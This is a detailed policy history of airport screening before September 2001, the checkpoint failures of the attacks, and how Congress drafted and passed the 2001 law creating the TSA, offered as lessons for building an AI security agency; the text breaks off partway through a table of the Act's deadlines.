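# The creation of the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security after September 2001, and what it suggests for an AI security agency

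## How airports were screened before September 2001

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is the federal agency that screens air passengers and their baggage in the United States. Congress created it in November 2001, ten weeks after 19 members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Two of the planes hit the World Trade Center in New York, one hit the Pentagon, and one crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. A year later, a second law merged 22 agencies, including the TSA, into a new cabinet department, the Department of Homeland Security. This history matters beyond aviation because a government may again have to build a security agency quickly, for example one with legal power to test, restrict or halt dangerous AI systems.

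Until the TSA took over, private companies screened passengers on behalf of the airlines, under rules that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote.

### Who did what

In 1973, after a run of hijackings, the FAA, which regulates civil aviation, began to require airlines to screen every passenger and carry-on bag. An airline could use its own staff, but most hired security firms. By 2000 almost 100 firms employed about 18,000 screeners, who checked more than two million people a day, according to *Aviation Security: Long-Standing Problems Impair Airport Screeners' Performance* (June 2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress. At Kennedy airport in New York or at Los Angeles, four or five firms might run checkpoints in different parts of the airport. The airport had no authority over them. Screeners could not arrest anyone, so they had to call the police,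 whom the airport provided.

The FAA set minimum standards, which included 12 hours of classroom training and 40 hours on the job. It also sent agents through checkpoints unannounced with hidden test objects. When a screener missed a standard object such as a gun, the FAA could fine the airline up to $11,000, but the fine did not fall on the firm that employed the screener. The FAA did not fine airlines for missed mock bombs, which are harder to spot, because it regarded those tests as training.

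Airlines treated screening as a cost, and screening firms competed for contracts on price. Officials in other countries told GAO that this competition lowered screeners' wages and made good screeners hard to keep. A longtime FAA security official told the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, that the airlines' approach to security regulation was to "decry, deny and delay". Congress had also put the FAA in an awkward position by telling it both to regulate the aviation industry and to promote it.

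### Pay, turnover and missed guns

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony given ten days after the attacks, reports that some firms at 14 of the 19 largest airports started screeners at $6.00 an hour or less. At five of those airports, the starting wage was the legal minimum of $5.15. At one airport GAO staff visited, screeners started at $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant there paid $7.

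Screeners left their jobs quickly. From May 1998 to April 1999, annual turnover averaged 126 per cent at 19 large airports. St. Louis reported 416 per cent, Atlanta 375 and Honolulu 37. At one airport, firms trained 993 screeners in about a year and still employed only 142 of them at the end. The work was both dull and stressful. Screeners spent hours checking near-identical X-ray images for dangerous objects that very rarely appeared, while passengers in the queue worried about missing their flights.

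Screeners' detection record was poor and got worse. They missed 13 per cent of the FAA's test objects in 1978, which the agency and the industry both called "significant and alarming" at the time, and 20 per cent in 1987. The FAA classed its results as sensitive from 1997 on, so no later rate is public, but GAO told Congress that detection kept declining between 1991 and 1999, and that screeners did even worse when testers behaved more like real attackers. Screeners found nearly 23,000 firearms in the 1990s, leading to more than 9,400 arrests, but these figures don't show how much they missed.

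The FAA also had trouble measuring its own progress. It reported one combined detection rate for carry-on bags, and that rate rose between 1998 and 1999 because the mix of tests changed, even though screeners got worse at finding both standard objects and mock bombs. The real rates are secret, so the figures in this example are invented. If screeners find 80 per cent of guns and 40 per cent of mock bombs, and agents use equal numbers of each, the combined rate is 60 per cent. If screeners find only 78 and 38 per cent the next year, but three in four tests now use guns, the combined rate rises to 68 per cent. GAO asked for separate goals, but the FAA refused because its parent department wanted to limit the number of goals.

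Would a different arrangement have worked better? Auditors visited five other countries to find out.

| Country | Who was responsible for screening | Screeners' hourly pay, in US dollars | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Airlines | At or slightly above 5.15 | 12 hours in class, 40 on the job |
| Canada | Airlines | 5.34 to start | 20 hours in class, 40 on the job |
| France | Airports | About 5.80 to start, at one firm | 60 hours, then 20 on the job |
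| Netherlands | Government, through a contractor | At least 7.50 | Guard's certificate, 40 hours, then two months on the job |
| United Kingdom | Airports | About 8 | No figure |
| Belgium | Airports | 14 to 15 | 40 hours, plus 4 to 64 on particular topics |

Officials in all five countries put annual screener turnover at about 50 per cent or less, and Belgium's main airport reported under 4 per cent. In a joint test in 1998, screeners in one of the five countries found more than twice as many objects as American screeners did. Public control does not explain why screeners stayed longer in Canada than in the United States, since airlines were responsible for screening in both countries and Canadian airlines paid little more. Canadian screeners did, however, earn more than the airport's fast-food workers, and they had public health insurance. Because the countries differed in so many ways,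 GAO could not tell which differences mattered, and it did not recommend changing who did the screening. The FAA had considered taking the duty away from the airlines but dropped the idea because the aviation industry could not agree on a replacement.

### The certification rule

A US law starts as a bill that the House of Representatives and the Senate must both pass. If their versions differ, a conference committee with members from both chambers usually writes a common text, which both vote on before the president signs it. The law that created the TSA went through this process in 39 days from the first floor vote. The Senate passed its bill on 11 October 2001, the House passed a very different one on 1 November, and President Bush signed the compromise on 19 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September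 11 Attack*. A law like this can authorize spending, but the money comes from separate appropriations laws.

A law often only tells an agency to write the detailed rule, which can take far longer than passing the law. In 1996, after TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, Congress directed the FAA to certify screening companies. A firm would have to meet performance standards to stay in business, which would make it responsible for its screeners along with the airline. GAO had asked for such standards in 1987.

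To set a standard for screeners, the FAA needed a way to measure their performance. It developed threat image projection software, which occasionally puts a picture of a gun or bomb on the X-ray screen and records whether the screener reacts. The agency published a first notice of its plans in March 1997, but in May 1998 the FAA (1998) withdrew it until the software had proved reliable. That took until January 1999. In February 1999, GAO reported that the agency expected to issue a final rule in late 2000, a date later pushed back to May 2001. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000, a senator who had proposed the original requirement complained, "Five years is too long to wait." The machines were also late. By March 2000, the FAA had 30 of them at six airports and still had about 1,380 to buy.

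Kenneth Mead, the Transportation Department's inspector general, or internal watchdog, testified before two Senate panels on 25 September 2001. In that testimony, *Actions Needed to Improve Aviation Security*, he said the FAA had been ready to issue the final rule in the week of 10 September. After the attacks, the department held it back so that new advisory teams could reconsider the requirements.

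Even on the May 2001 timetable, the FAA did not expect to certify its first screening company until 2002, so it would be too much to say that the missing rule let the hijackers through. The proposed rule was also weaker than some had wanted. A presidential commission under Vice President Al Gore had urged airlines to choose contractors on performance. *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, says the proposal still let airlines take the lowest bid whatever the bidder's record. The FAA was counting on the standards themselves to push firms into paying more.

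The government could not always enforce existing rules against the firms either. In 2000 three managers at Argenbright Security pleaded guilty to falsifying documents about background checks on screeners in Philadelphia. The company paid over $1 million in fines and restitution but kept its other contracts. On 11 September 2001 it ran the checkpoints that the hijackers used at Washington Dulles and Newark.

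### The hijackers at the checkpoints

All 19 hijackers passed through airport security on September 11. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Dulles, the only one of the airports with cameras at the relevant checkpoint. *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes the screening of the five men who boarded American Airlines Flight 77 there. Three of them set off the first metal detector, and one of those three passed through a second without setting it off. The other two, Majed Moqed and Nawaf al Hazmi, set off both, so a screener checked them with a hand-held wand and let them through. The video shows an unidentified object clipped to the rim of al Hazmi's back pocket. A screening expert who reviewed the video for the Commission called the wanding "marginal at best" because the screener never established what had triggered the alarm.

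Before September 2001, passengers could carry small pocket knives onto planes. FAA guidelines barred knives with blades of four inches (about ten centimetres) or longer, and the airlines' checkpoint guide, which the FAA had approved, expressly allowed shorter ones. According to the 9/11 Commission, the FAA allowed small knives because it did not consider them menacing, most local laws permitted them, and detectors sensitive enough to find them would have gone off constantly. In 1993 the agency had rejected a ban on all knives because it feared false alarms and longer queues. The metal detectors used in 2001 were set to detect at least as much metal as a .22-calibre handgun contains.

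The same guide prohibited box cutters but did not explain how screeners should tell them from permitted utility knives. *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement from January 2004, gives as its best hypothesis that a number of the hijackers carried permitted knives. The hijackers had bought at least two folding multi-tools with locking blades, which were not found among the belongings they left behind. The staff wrote that the plotters had rehearsed on test flights, wanted a method that would work at any checkpoint, and "did not count on a sloppy screener".

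If reports from the flights are right, some banned items did pass the screeners. A flight attendant on American 11 and a passenger on United 175 reported Mace or something like it, and a passenger on Flight 77 reported box cutters. The guide banned box cutters from the cabin, and also Mace unless the airline expressly permitted it. It is hard to say whether a competent screener would have found these items, since small items with little metal could pass the detectors and look harmless on an X-ray. Staff turnover does not seem to have made much difference to the outcome. In the 1998–99 figures, turnover was 207 per cent at Boston's Logan airport, where two of the flights began, and 90 per cent at Dulles, and hijackers got through screening at both.

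### Rules, cockpit doors and intelligence

The checkpoint was one of several layers of security, and the others failed more completely. On September 11, a computer program or an airline agent selected ten of the 19 hijackers for extra scrutiny. This affected only their checked bags, which airlines scanned for explosives or held until the passenger had boarded. Before 1997, selected passengers also had their carry-on bags specially searched. The government ended that practice mainly because of concerns about discrimination and delays. The decision also fit its view of the threat as a bomber who checks a bag but doesn't board the plane.

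The FAA's no-fly list held 12 names, while the State Department's watchlist of known and suspected terrorists held about 60,000, including two of the hijackers. The longtime head of the FAA's security division testified that he had never heard of the State Department list until a Commission hearing in January 2004. According to JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security* (2005), the Commission's staff counted at least 52 FAA warnings or pieces of intelligence about al-Qaeda between April and September 2001, but none was specific enough to trigger particular precautions. The FAA had considered suicide hijacking as early as 1998, but it told airlines in 2000 and early 2001 that it had no indication of any group "currently thinking in that direction".

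Planes had few defenses against a hijacker who got past screening. The FAA had 33 armed air marshals and assigned them to international flights. Cockpit doors were flimsy, and crews learned to cooperate with hijackers, land the plane and let others negotiate, because hijackers had always made demands. A stronger door alone would have achieved little while crews were taught to cooperate. When stronger doors were proposed in early 2001, the security chairman of the main pilots' union said he would open even a vault door if a hijacker had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

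This evidence suggests that the attack succeeded mainly because of failures in rules, doctrine and intelligence, and only partly because of failures by screeners. A well-paid, well-trained workforce applying the rules in force on 10 September would probably have let most or all of the 19 men board with their knives. In September 2001, before either chamber of Congress had voted on a bill, the Los Angeles Times' *How Did Hijackers Get Past Airport Security?* had already pointed to the tolerated knives, the profiling that ignored suicide missions and the weak cockpits.

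Several of these faults were also fixed quickly. Passengers on the fourth plane heard by telephone what had happened to the others, and that same morning they abandoned the old doctrine and fought back. By mid-November, before the TSA existed in law, airlines had secured the cockpit doors on 97 per cent of US passenger aircraft, according to *Status of Airline Security After September 11, 2001* (Mead, 2001). The FAA also stopped allowing small knives in the cabin.

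That last change made screening quality matter far more than it had on September 11, because screeners now had to find knives. That same month, a passenger at Chicago's O'Hare airport got through a United Airlines checkpoint with seven knives, a stun gun and a can of pepper spray.

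## Deciding who screens and passing the law in 69 days

Within weeks of the attacks, Congress broadly agreed that the federal government should take over airport screening from the airlines. Members disagreed about whether the screeners should be federal employees or contractors, and about which department should run screening. They settled both questions in the Aviation and Transportation Security Act (the 2001 Act), which President Bush signed 69 days after the attacks. More than half of that time passed after the Senate had unanimously approved a bill.

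### The options in September

The Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees aviation, held its first hearing on 20 September. In the committee's transcript, *Airport Security* (2005), Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon described a 15-year pattern in which a disaster was followed by outrage, then expert recommendations, then "slow motion implementation". He wanted to use the existing recommendations from GAO and the Transportation Department's inspector general as a to-do list. Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas hoped to pass a bill by the following week.

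The Bush administration had not yet chosen a policy. Norman Mineta, the transportation secretary, had set up two teams to study airports and aircraft, with reports due by 1 October. According to Government Executive's *Airport security won’t be turned over to the government yet* (2001), he told the senators that a federal takeover would involve about 28,000 people and cost $1.8 billion, but he would not say whether he wanted one.

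The government had four main options. It could leave the airlines' contractors in place and tighten the rules, take over responsibility for screening and supervise the contractors itself, or hire the screeners as federal employees. Mineta's airport team was also looking at a fourth option, a nonprofit group, but neither chamber took up that idea.

Ernest Hollings, the South Carolina Democrat who chaired the committee, introduced his bill the next day, 21 September. It would make the screeners federal employees. According to the findings in the U.S. Congress print, GAO and other investigators had recommended making airport security personnel a federal responsibility. GAO's June 2000 report on screeners, however, did not recommend this.

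At first a federal takeover had support in both parties. The Los Angeles Times' *Mineta, Senators Clash Over Airport Security* listed several prominent Republicans who favored it or were open to it, including Dick Armey, the House majority leader. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush promised on 27 September to "put the federal government in charge of airport security and screening services". His promise could mean employing the screeners or only supervising them.

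The administration's draft text, published by Government Executive as *Bush draft airport security proposal* (2001), took a middle course. Federal managers would run every checkpoint, with a federal law enforcement officer present. Eighteen months after the takeover, the screeners would become federal employees by default, but the secretary could keep contractors at a particular airport if he judged that they would provide equal or better security. Before deciding, he would have to consider an inspector general's report comparing federal and contract screeners.

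The draft also gave a practical reason not to require federal employees immediately. The screening companies could cancel their contracts with the airlines on 30 days' notice, and screeners who expected to lose their jobs might leave before the government had replaced them. The administration feared that the resulting shortage of screeners could ground the aviation system.

The Senate passed Hollings's bill 100 to 0 on 11 October. Before the vote, senators had spent some time on an amendment to help laid-off aviation workers, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Aviation Security Act* (2001). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aviation Security Bill Clears U.S. Senate*, a White House spokesman expressed "serious concerns" about federalizing the screeners but said the president was eager to sign a security bill soon.

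### Federal employees or supervised contractors

Don Young of Alaska, the Republican chairman of the House Transportation Committee, introduced a rival bill on 17 October. Eight days later, Bush endorsed it as the "quickest, most effective way to increase aviation security" in the *President's Letter Supporting Aviation Security Bill* (White House, 2001).

The two bills were more alike than the speeches about them suggested. Both put the government in charge of screening, and both called for stricter background checks, more air marshals and stronger cockpit doors. Young's bill let the head of a new agency choose between federal employees and contractors as screeners, though the Congressional Research Service noted that most of the bill's supporters wanted contractors.

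The House debated the question on 1 November (Congressional Record, *Secure Transportation for America Act of 2001*, 2001). Supporters of federal screeners argued that companies competing on price had failed for 30 years and that Young's bill would keep the same companies in place. Richard Gephardt, the Democratic leader, asked whether members wanted to contract out the Capitol Police, the Marines or the FBI. Jerry Costello of Illinois doubted that the FBI and CIA would share sensitive information about suspected terrorists with contract workers who might stay only a few weeks.

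Peter DeFazio of Oregon doubted that aviation officials could make a screening company check its employees if a criminal court could not. "What is a better Federal regulator than parole?" he asked. Argenbright, the company convicted over its background checks in Philadelphia, was already under a court's supervision, and prosecutors were accusing it of breaking the terms.

William Lipinski of Illinois also made an economic argument. He said the number of people boarding flights had fallen by 25 per cent from the year before, and he thought passengers would stay away until they trusted the checkpoints. If he was right, visibly changing the screeners' uniform and employer had some value even before it improved detection.

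Young's side answered that the screeners' employer mattered only as a means to safety. John Duncan of Tennessee said civil service rules made it almost impossible to fire a bad federal worker. Under Young's bill, a federal supervisor could have a contract screener dismissed, and the government could fine or replace the screening company. Robin Hayes of North Carolina, a pilot, pointed out that airline pilots and mechanics work for private employers under federal licenses, and that contractors guard federal courthouses.

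John Mica of Florida, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, argued that the debate was about the wrong failure. The FAA had allowed knives with blades of up to four inches, he said, and screeners could only be as good as their rules and equipment. He thought the main problem was that the government took years to issue a rule. Mica was wrong to say that box cutters were unrestricted, because the airlines' checkpoint guide banned them, but the 9/11 Commission's later work largely supports his main point.

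Both sides also used foreign examples. Duncan said that hijackings in Europe had fallen sharply in the 1990s, after most screening there went private, and he cited a former security chief of the Israeli airline El Al who opposed a federal workforce. Hollings cited El Al in support of a federal workforce, and later told the Senate that Europe had seen 20 hijackings in eight years and El Al none in 30. But El Al also questioned passengers at length, checked them again at boarding and kept its cockpit doors shut throughout the flight, so its record is weak evidence about who should employ screeners.

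Self-interest also played a part. Armey, who had been open to a takeover in September, now said it would create a jobs program for unions and the Democratic Party, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Politics, Security Don’t Mix*. Gephardt accused the screening companies of hiring lobbyists to save their contracts.

### Failures at the checkpoints during the delay

While Congress debated, the screening contractors' continued failures strengthened the case against them. Gephardt told the House that a man had boarded a plane with a gun in his bag the week before, and that seven of 20 screeners at one airport had failed a surprise FAA test. Two days after the House vote, the passenger with seven knives got through screening at O'Hare.

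More cases came up in the final Senate debate on 16 November, printed after an unrelated item in the Congressional Record's *Afghan Women and Children Relief Act of 2001* (2001). Byron Dorgan of North Dakota described a man who had carried two meat cleavers through a checkpoint and a woman found with a loaded pistol who said she had taken it on earlier flights. That same day, a screener at Boston's Logan airport had fallen asleep. Nobody knew how many people had walked past, so the airport called passengers off their planes to screen them again.

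These incidents were good evidence against the old system, which almost nobody in Congress still defended, but weaker evidence against Young's plan, because the companies were not yet working for a federal security agency. Still, the incidents made it harder for politicians to defend the companies publicly.

### Justice or Transportation

The second dispute got far less attention. In the Senate bill, an amendment by Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, put screeners under the attorney general, who heads the Justice Department. Burns later told the Senate that it had accepted his amendment by voice vote without debate, and he took some of the blame for that.

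He argued that a department that worked alongside the airlines had a conflict of interest and should not police them, just as football teams do not referee their own games. The Justice Department already handled intelligence and knew how to guard secure areas, so it could start sooner. Public Citizen's *Lawmakers Should Make Public Safety a Priority* also favored Justice, arguing that the Transportation Department was neither a national security agency nor mainly a law enforcement one.

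As an example of what worried them, Hollings said that when he pressed for strict checks on foreign flights, the transportation secretary objected that Anchorage would lose business to Vancouver.

The Justice Department did not want responsibility for the screeners. On 29 October, 18 days after the Senate voted to give it that responsibility, an assistant attorney general wrote to Young that the department's resources "would be better spent carrying out our current mission", meaning the fight against terrorism. The ACLU's *Letter to Conferees on Civil Liberties Issues in Aviation Security Bills* (2001) quotes this letter. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, preferred the Transportation Department for a different reason. Airport searches need no warrant or suspicion, and the ACLU feared that a law enforcement department would use them to look for evidence of unrelated crimes.

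Mica objected that the Senate bill divided responsibility, giving screening to Justice but leaving airport law enforcement with Transportation and technology decisions with the FAA. He challenged anyone in the House to draw a diagram of how it would work. Oberstar, the senior Democrat on the Transportation Committee, replied that the bill gave Justice four clearly defined tasks.

Young's bill avoided the split by creating one agency, the TSA, inside the Transportation Department but outside the FAA. This separated security from the regulator that Congress had once told to promote aviation, though both would still report to the same secretary. The House had the better case, because Justice had refused the work. The TSA stayed in the Transportation Department only until March 2003, when it moved to the Department of Homeland Security.

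### The House vote and the conference

On 1 November Oberstar offered the Senate's version as a substitute for Young's bill, and the House rejected it by 218 votes to 214. If it had passed, it would have gone directly to the president, according to PBS NewsHour (2001). If three members had switched from no to yes, Bush could have signed a law about two weeks sooner, and the Justice Department would have been in charge of airport screening.

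The House then passed Young's bill by 286 to 139, which sent the two versions to a conference committee. Gephardt feared the bill would never come out of the committee, News On 6 reported in *Failure to get Senate bill through House*.

House Republicans were under considerable pressure. The Senate vote had been unanimous, Thanksgiving travel was approaching, and Bush had signaled that he would sign whichever version reached him, which left them little reason to hold out. Hollings complained that the president had been "all over the lot", first ready to sign the Senate bill and then working to defeat it. Hollings and Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader, helped broker a deal, according to Government Executive's *Congress passes bill federalizing airport security*.

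Both chambers approved the aviation security bill on 16 November, the Senate without opposition and the House by 410 to 9 (PBS NewsHour, *Congress Sends Aviation Security Bill to President*, 2001). Bush signed it three days later at Reagan National Airport.

### The terms of the compromise

The Senate won the argument over employees and the House won the argument over the department.

| Question | Senate bill | House bill | 2001 Act |
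|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the screeners? | Federal government | The new agency decides | Federal government, within one year |
| Which department? | Justice | Transportation, through the TSA | Transportation, through the TSA |
| Who may be a screener? | Citizens of at least five years' standing | Citizens and nationals | Citizens |
| What is the security fee? | $2.50 per boarding passenger, paid by airlines | Up to $2.50 per one-way trip, paid by passengers | $2.50 per boarding, up to $5 one way, paid by passengers |

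Several other clauses gave something to the side that had lost. These are the main ones, mostly as the Congressional Research Service set them out:

- **Discipline.** The TSA could dismiss screeners at will, and screeners could not strike. This met Duncan's complaint about civil service protection. The conferees left health care, workers' compensation and whistleblower protection to the Transportation Department's discretion.
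- **Pilot program.** Up to five airports, each from a different size category, could volunteer to keep private screeners under federal supervisors.
- **Opt-out.** Three years after enactment, any airport could apply to go back to a private company. The company had to be under US control, and the government had to be satisfied that it would match the security that federal screeners provided.
- **Transition.** The government would take over the airlines' screening contracts within 90 days and could extend them while it hired. This dealt with much of the administration's worry about a gap between the old workforce and the new one.
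- **Checked bags.** Within 60 days, airports had to check every bag by some means, such as a search, a dog or a match between bags and passengers on board. By 31 December 2002 every bag had to go through an explosive detection system, a machine that scans for bombs automatically.
- **Liability.** Congress limited the damages that victims of the attacks could claim from aircraft makers, airports, New York City and the owners of the World Trade Center. It gave the security companies no such protection. McCain objected that the beneficiaries had bought access through lobbyists and campaign money.

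The Act went further than the Senate's bill by requiring federal screeners at every commercial airport outside the pilot program. The Los Angeles Times had described the Senate bill as putting more than 18,000 federal screeners at the busiest airports, and Mica had complained that it set different rules for 319 small airports.

At the signing, Bush emphasized the opt-out, which his side had won, praising it as a method that had "worked well in Israel and Western Europe", according to USINFO's *Transcript* (2001).

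Under the administration's October draft, the inspector general's comparison would have come before the workforce became federal. The compromise reversed that order. The government first hired a national workforce, and would later use the five pilot airports to test whether private companies could do as well. By then, changing course would be much harder because tens of thousands of federal employees would be in place.

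### What made the speed possible

Much of the 2001 Act's text already existed in some form. Young's staff took their interim hiring standards for screeners largely from the FAA's unfinished certification rule. Dorgan had twice attached to other bills a requirement that foreign airlines send passenger lists ahead of their flights, and both times a dispute over committee jurisdiction in the House had stopped it. It became law on the third attempt, in the Act, after the attacks had made it much harder to block.

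The two chambers also had only two major conflicts to resolve in conference, by the Congressional Research Service's count: who would employ the screeners and which department would be in charge. Congress could therefore settle dozens of provisions on air marshals, cockpit doors and background checks without a long fight.

Committees also gave up some of their usual rights. The House Science Committee had a claim to review the research parts of Young's bill, but its chairman waived that review in a letter of 30 October, on the condition that the committee keep its future jurisdiction.

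Perhaps most important, the screening companies losing the work had few allies, and the airlines were content to give it up. The airlines' trade association welcomed the law. Hollings said that pilots, flight attendants, airport managers and mayors supported it too. Taking a profitable activity away from a well-regarded industry would have met more resistance.

### What Congress left unexamined

Staff rushed to finish the final text, working through the night of 15 November. At about five in the morning, their computer crashed and destroyed part of the agreed text. They rebuilt it from memory and notes in time to file it, but in the process left the words "war" and "terrorism" out of a clause on when airlines must honor tickets from a rival that has suspended service. McCain and Hollings promised to correct the mistake in a later bill.

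Some senators had barely seen the bill they were passing. Ted Stevens of Alaska, a member of the conference, said he had first read it that morning. He could not tell whether it required screening equipment in villages served only by small planes. He regretted not signing the conference report, and said he had not had access to it or to the bill. John Kerry of Massachusetts said the deadline for scanning all checked bags was a year earlier than the 2005 date he had once proposed, but the actual deadline was the end of 2002.

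Senators also disagreed about how far the country was from meeting it. Kerry said airports screened about 3 per cent of checked bags. Hollings said less than 5 per cent and Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut said less than 10, both citing the same inspector general.

The largest gap concerned the number of employees. Mineta's 20 September figure of 28,000 full-time posts, at about $1.8 billion a year, came from the FAA. That is roughly $64,000 per post. Public Citizen put a federal screener's pay at about $25,000, so the FAA's estimate presumably included much besides wages. The administration's October draft gave the number of employees as "in excess of 20,000", and Mica cited 31,000 from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. Lipinski answered that nobody knew where the 31,000 came from.

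None of these numbers was close. According to Government Executive's *Transportation Security Administration may need more than 70,000 employees* (2002), the early estimates started from the contractors' existing workforce of about 30,000, who screened carry-on bags. The Act also required screening every checked bag, which would take another 25,000 to 30,000 people. By April 2002 officials thought the TSA might need as many as 72,000 employees in all.

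The cost estimates also rose. In December 2001 the Congressional Research Service reported estimates of up to $5 billion for the whole Act. By April 2002 the TSA projected that it would need $6.8 billion that year, with about $1 billion coming from the passenger fee. Burns had warned before the final vote that even the Congressional Budget Office could not estimate the cost of the new bureaucracy.

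### Whether haste explains the result

The speed at which Congress passed the law explains only some of these gaps. A slower conference would have caught the missing words in the ticket clause, and Stevens would have had time to read the bill.

But Congress moved at less than full speed for most of the 69 days. Hollings introduced his bill after ten days, and the Senate voted on it 20 days later. The House took another 21 days to pass its own version, and the conference took 15. The two Senate votes were 36 days apart, and the fight over federal employees accounts for most of that delay. By contrast, the House had passed a $15 billion rescue for the airlines on 21 September, ten days after the attacks.

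The delay changed the law and in some ways improved it. During those weeks, the Justice Department refused to take on the screeners, and the House proposed a single agency that would cover all forms of transport and have the power to issue emergency rules quickly. If Congress had acted faster, it would have enacted the Senate bill and put the screeners under the Justice Department.

The delay also left travelers less exposed than the speeches implied. National Guard troops were already standing at checkpoints, other agencies had lent officers to serve as air marshals, and the airlines were securing their cockpit doors. The Act gave the government a year to install its own screeners, so passing it in October would have done little to protect travelers that Thanksgiving. Burns doubted that the new protections would be in place even by the following Thanksgiving.

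Haste explains the staffing estimate less well than it explains the other gaps. Mineta gave the figure of 28,000 screeners on the ninth day, and news reports of the final vote on the 66th day still used it. Congress had eight weeks to ask whether that many people could also screen checked bags, but for five of those weeks it mainly argued about who would employ them.

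## Writing the agency's powers, money and deadlines

Congress wanted the TSA to move faster than the FAA had, so the 2001 Act set deadlines for the agency and exempted it from several procedures that slow down most of the federal government.

The *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) is more than 40 pages long. Most of the TSA's powers are in section 101, which added section 114 to title 49 of the U.S. Code, the part of the compiled federal statutes that covers transportation.

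### The under secretary

An under secretary of transportation would run the TSA. Under section 114(b), the president appointed the under secretary for a five-year term with the Senate's consent. The appointee needed experience in transportation or security and could not own shares in companies in either field. The term could outlast a president, but it gave little protection because section 114(b) did not restrict the president's power to dismiss the under secretary early.

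Section 101(c) put the job one step below cabinet secretaries on the federal pay scale and allowed a yearly bonus of up to 30 per cent. Hollings thought who got the job mattered more than the wording of the law. According to the Congressional Record (2001), he told the Senate that the president had to appoint "a hard charger", because someone who worried about the airlines' business would not change the department's habits.

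The TSA became responsible for security in every form of transport. In a national emergency it would also coordinate other departments' transport work, but section 114(g) left those departments' legal authority intact, so the under secretary could not overrule them. The FAA could block a security measure that might make an aircraft unsafe to fly, unless the secretary of transportation overrode the FAA's decision.

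A transitional clause, section 101(g)(5), let the secretary or a deputy use the under secretary's aviation powers until the first under secretary took office. The TSA could therefore start work before the Senate had confirmed anyone to lead it.

### Emergency rules

To issue a binding rule, a federal agency must usually publish a draft, invite public comments, and explain its final choice. For major rules, an executive order also requires an analysis of costs and benefits. An agency can skip the comments if it has good cause, but a court may later decide the cause was not good enough.

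Under section 114(l)(2), if the under secretary decided that a rule or security directive was needed immediately to protect transportation, he had to issue it without notice, comments or the secretary's approval. The clause overrode any other law or executive order, including any order requiring a cost-benefit analysis.

This could save months on a rule whose content was already clear. It would have helped less with the FAA's unfinished certification rule, because an emergency power could not make the measurement software reliable. The FAA had also banned small knives from the cabin before the TSA existed. The main gains were probably legal certainty and the freedom to act without first persuading the secretary.

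Airlines, airports and passengers lost the chance to point out an emergency rule's mistakes and costs before it took effect. Instead, Section 102 created the Transportation Security Oversight Board to review each emergency rule afterwards, with 30 days to ratify or disapprove it. The board's seven members were the secretaries of transportation, defense and the treasury, the attorney general, the director of the CIA, and one representative each from the National Security Council and the Office of Homeland Security, a White House coordinating office that Bush had created in October. The first five could send deputies.

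This was a weak substitute. Every member of the Board worked for the president, and its chairman was the secretary of transportation, whose advance approval the Act had waived. The Board had 30 days to review a rule but had to meet only once a quarter. If it did nothing, the rule stayed in force unless the under secretary ended it.

The Act also did not give emergency rules an expiry date. A one-year limit, for example, would have let the TSA act at once but required it to take public comments if it wanted to keep a rule longer.

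### Buying equipment

Most federal agencies buy under a government-wide rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which generally requires open competition and a written justification for any exception. Losing bidders can protest to GAO. In the 1990s Congress let the FAA write its own, looser purchasing system. Section 114(o) applied that system to the TSA's purchases of equipment, supplies and materials, and let the under secretary modify it.

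The TSA needed this speed because it had about 13 months to equip every commercial airport with explosive detection systems. Borrowing an existing system let it begin buying without first writing purchasing rules, and choose suppliers with fewer formal steps. But it also removed outside scrutiny of individual awards, since protests went to an office in the FAA instead of to GAO. Congress kept one important check in Section 114(p), which left the TSA subject to the inspector general, who could investigate how it had spent the money, though usually only after it had signed the contracts.

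The exemption had no end date either. Congress repealed it in December 2007, about five years after the baggage deadline, through a spending law that amended section 114.

### The passenger fee and the charge on airlines

Section 118 required the TSA to charge passengers up to $2.50 each time they boarded a plane, with a limit of $5 for a one-way trip. A passenger who flew nonstop in both directions would pay $5. Someone who changed planes twice each way would board six times and, because of the limit, pay $10 instead of $15. John McCain of Arizona, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, defended the limit as fair to people in remote areas, who often have to take several flights.

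An agency normally has to go through public rulemaking before it imposes a fee. Congress waived that requirement so that the TSA could announce the fee in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and start collecting it within 60 days or as soon as possible afterwards. Passengers and airlines lost their chance to comment, but this mattered less because the statute capped the fee.

Congress expected that the fee might fall short. McCain told the Senate that $2.50 "may not do it", while Hollings said people had repeatedly offered to pay $25 or more per ticket for security. The Act therefore let the TSA charge the airlines for the difference, up to the total they had paid for screening in 2000. Through fiscal year 2004, no airline would owe more than it had paid in 2000. After that, the TSA could divide the charge among the airlines by market share or another measure.

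Airlines were not supposed to profit from handing a duty to the government. But the limit tied their contribution to what they had spent on the system that Congress had just condemned, so an airline that had bought the cheapest screening would owe the least. The TSA had to work out what each airline had spent, and section 118 barred the courts from reviewing its figures. That prevented lawsuits from holding up the money, but it left an airline with nowhere outside the agency to contest a wrong figure.

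Congress kept control of the spending. The TSA could collect the fees only to the extent that an appropriations law had already provided for spending them. For the rest of the agency's costs, the Act authorized "such sums as may be necessary" through 2005. It also authorized $500 million to help airlines pay for cockpit doors and other equipment, and $1.5 billion to reimburse airports and some businesses there for the cost of meeting new security requirements. The passenger fee would cover about 15 per cent of what the TSA expected to need in 2002, so general taxpayers would pay for most of the new system.

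### What the deadlines assumed

The Act set dozens of dates, some for minor reports. Four of them determined how the TSA spent its first year.

| Deadline | Requirement | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (18 January 2002) | A system to screen every checked bag, section 110(b) | Existing methods would do until the machines arrived |
| Three months (19 February 2002) | The TSA takes over aviation security from the FAA, section 101(g) | The screening companies would keep working, now for the government |
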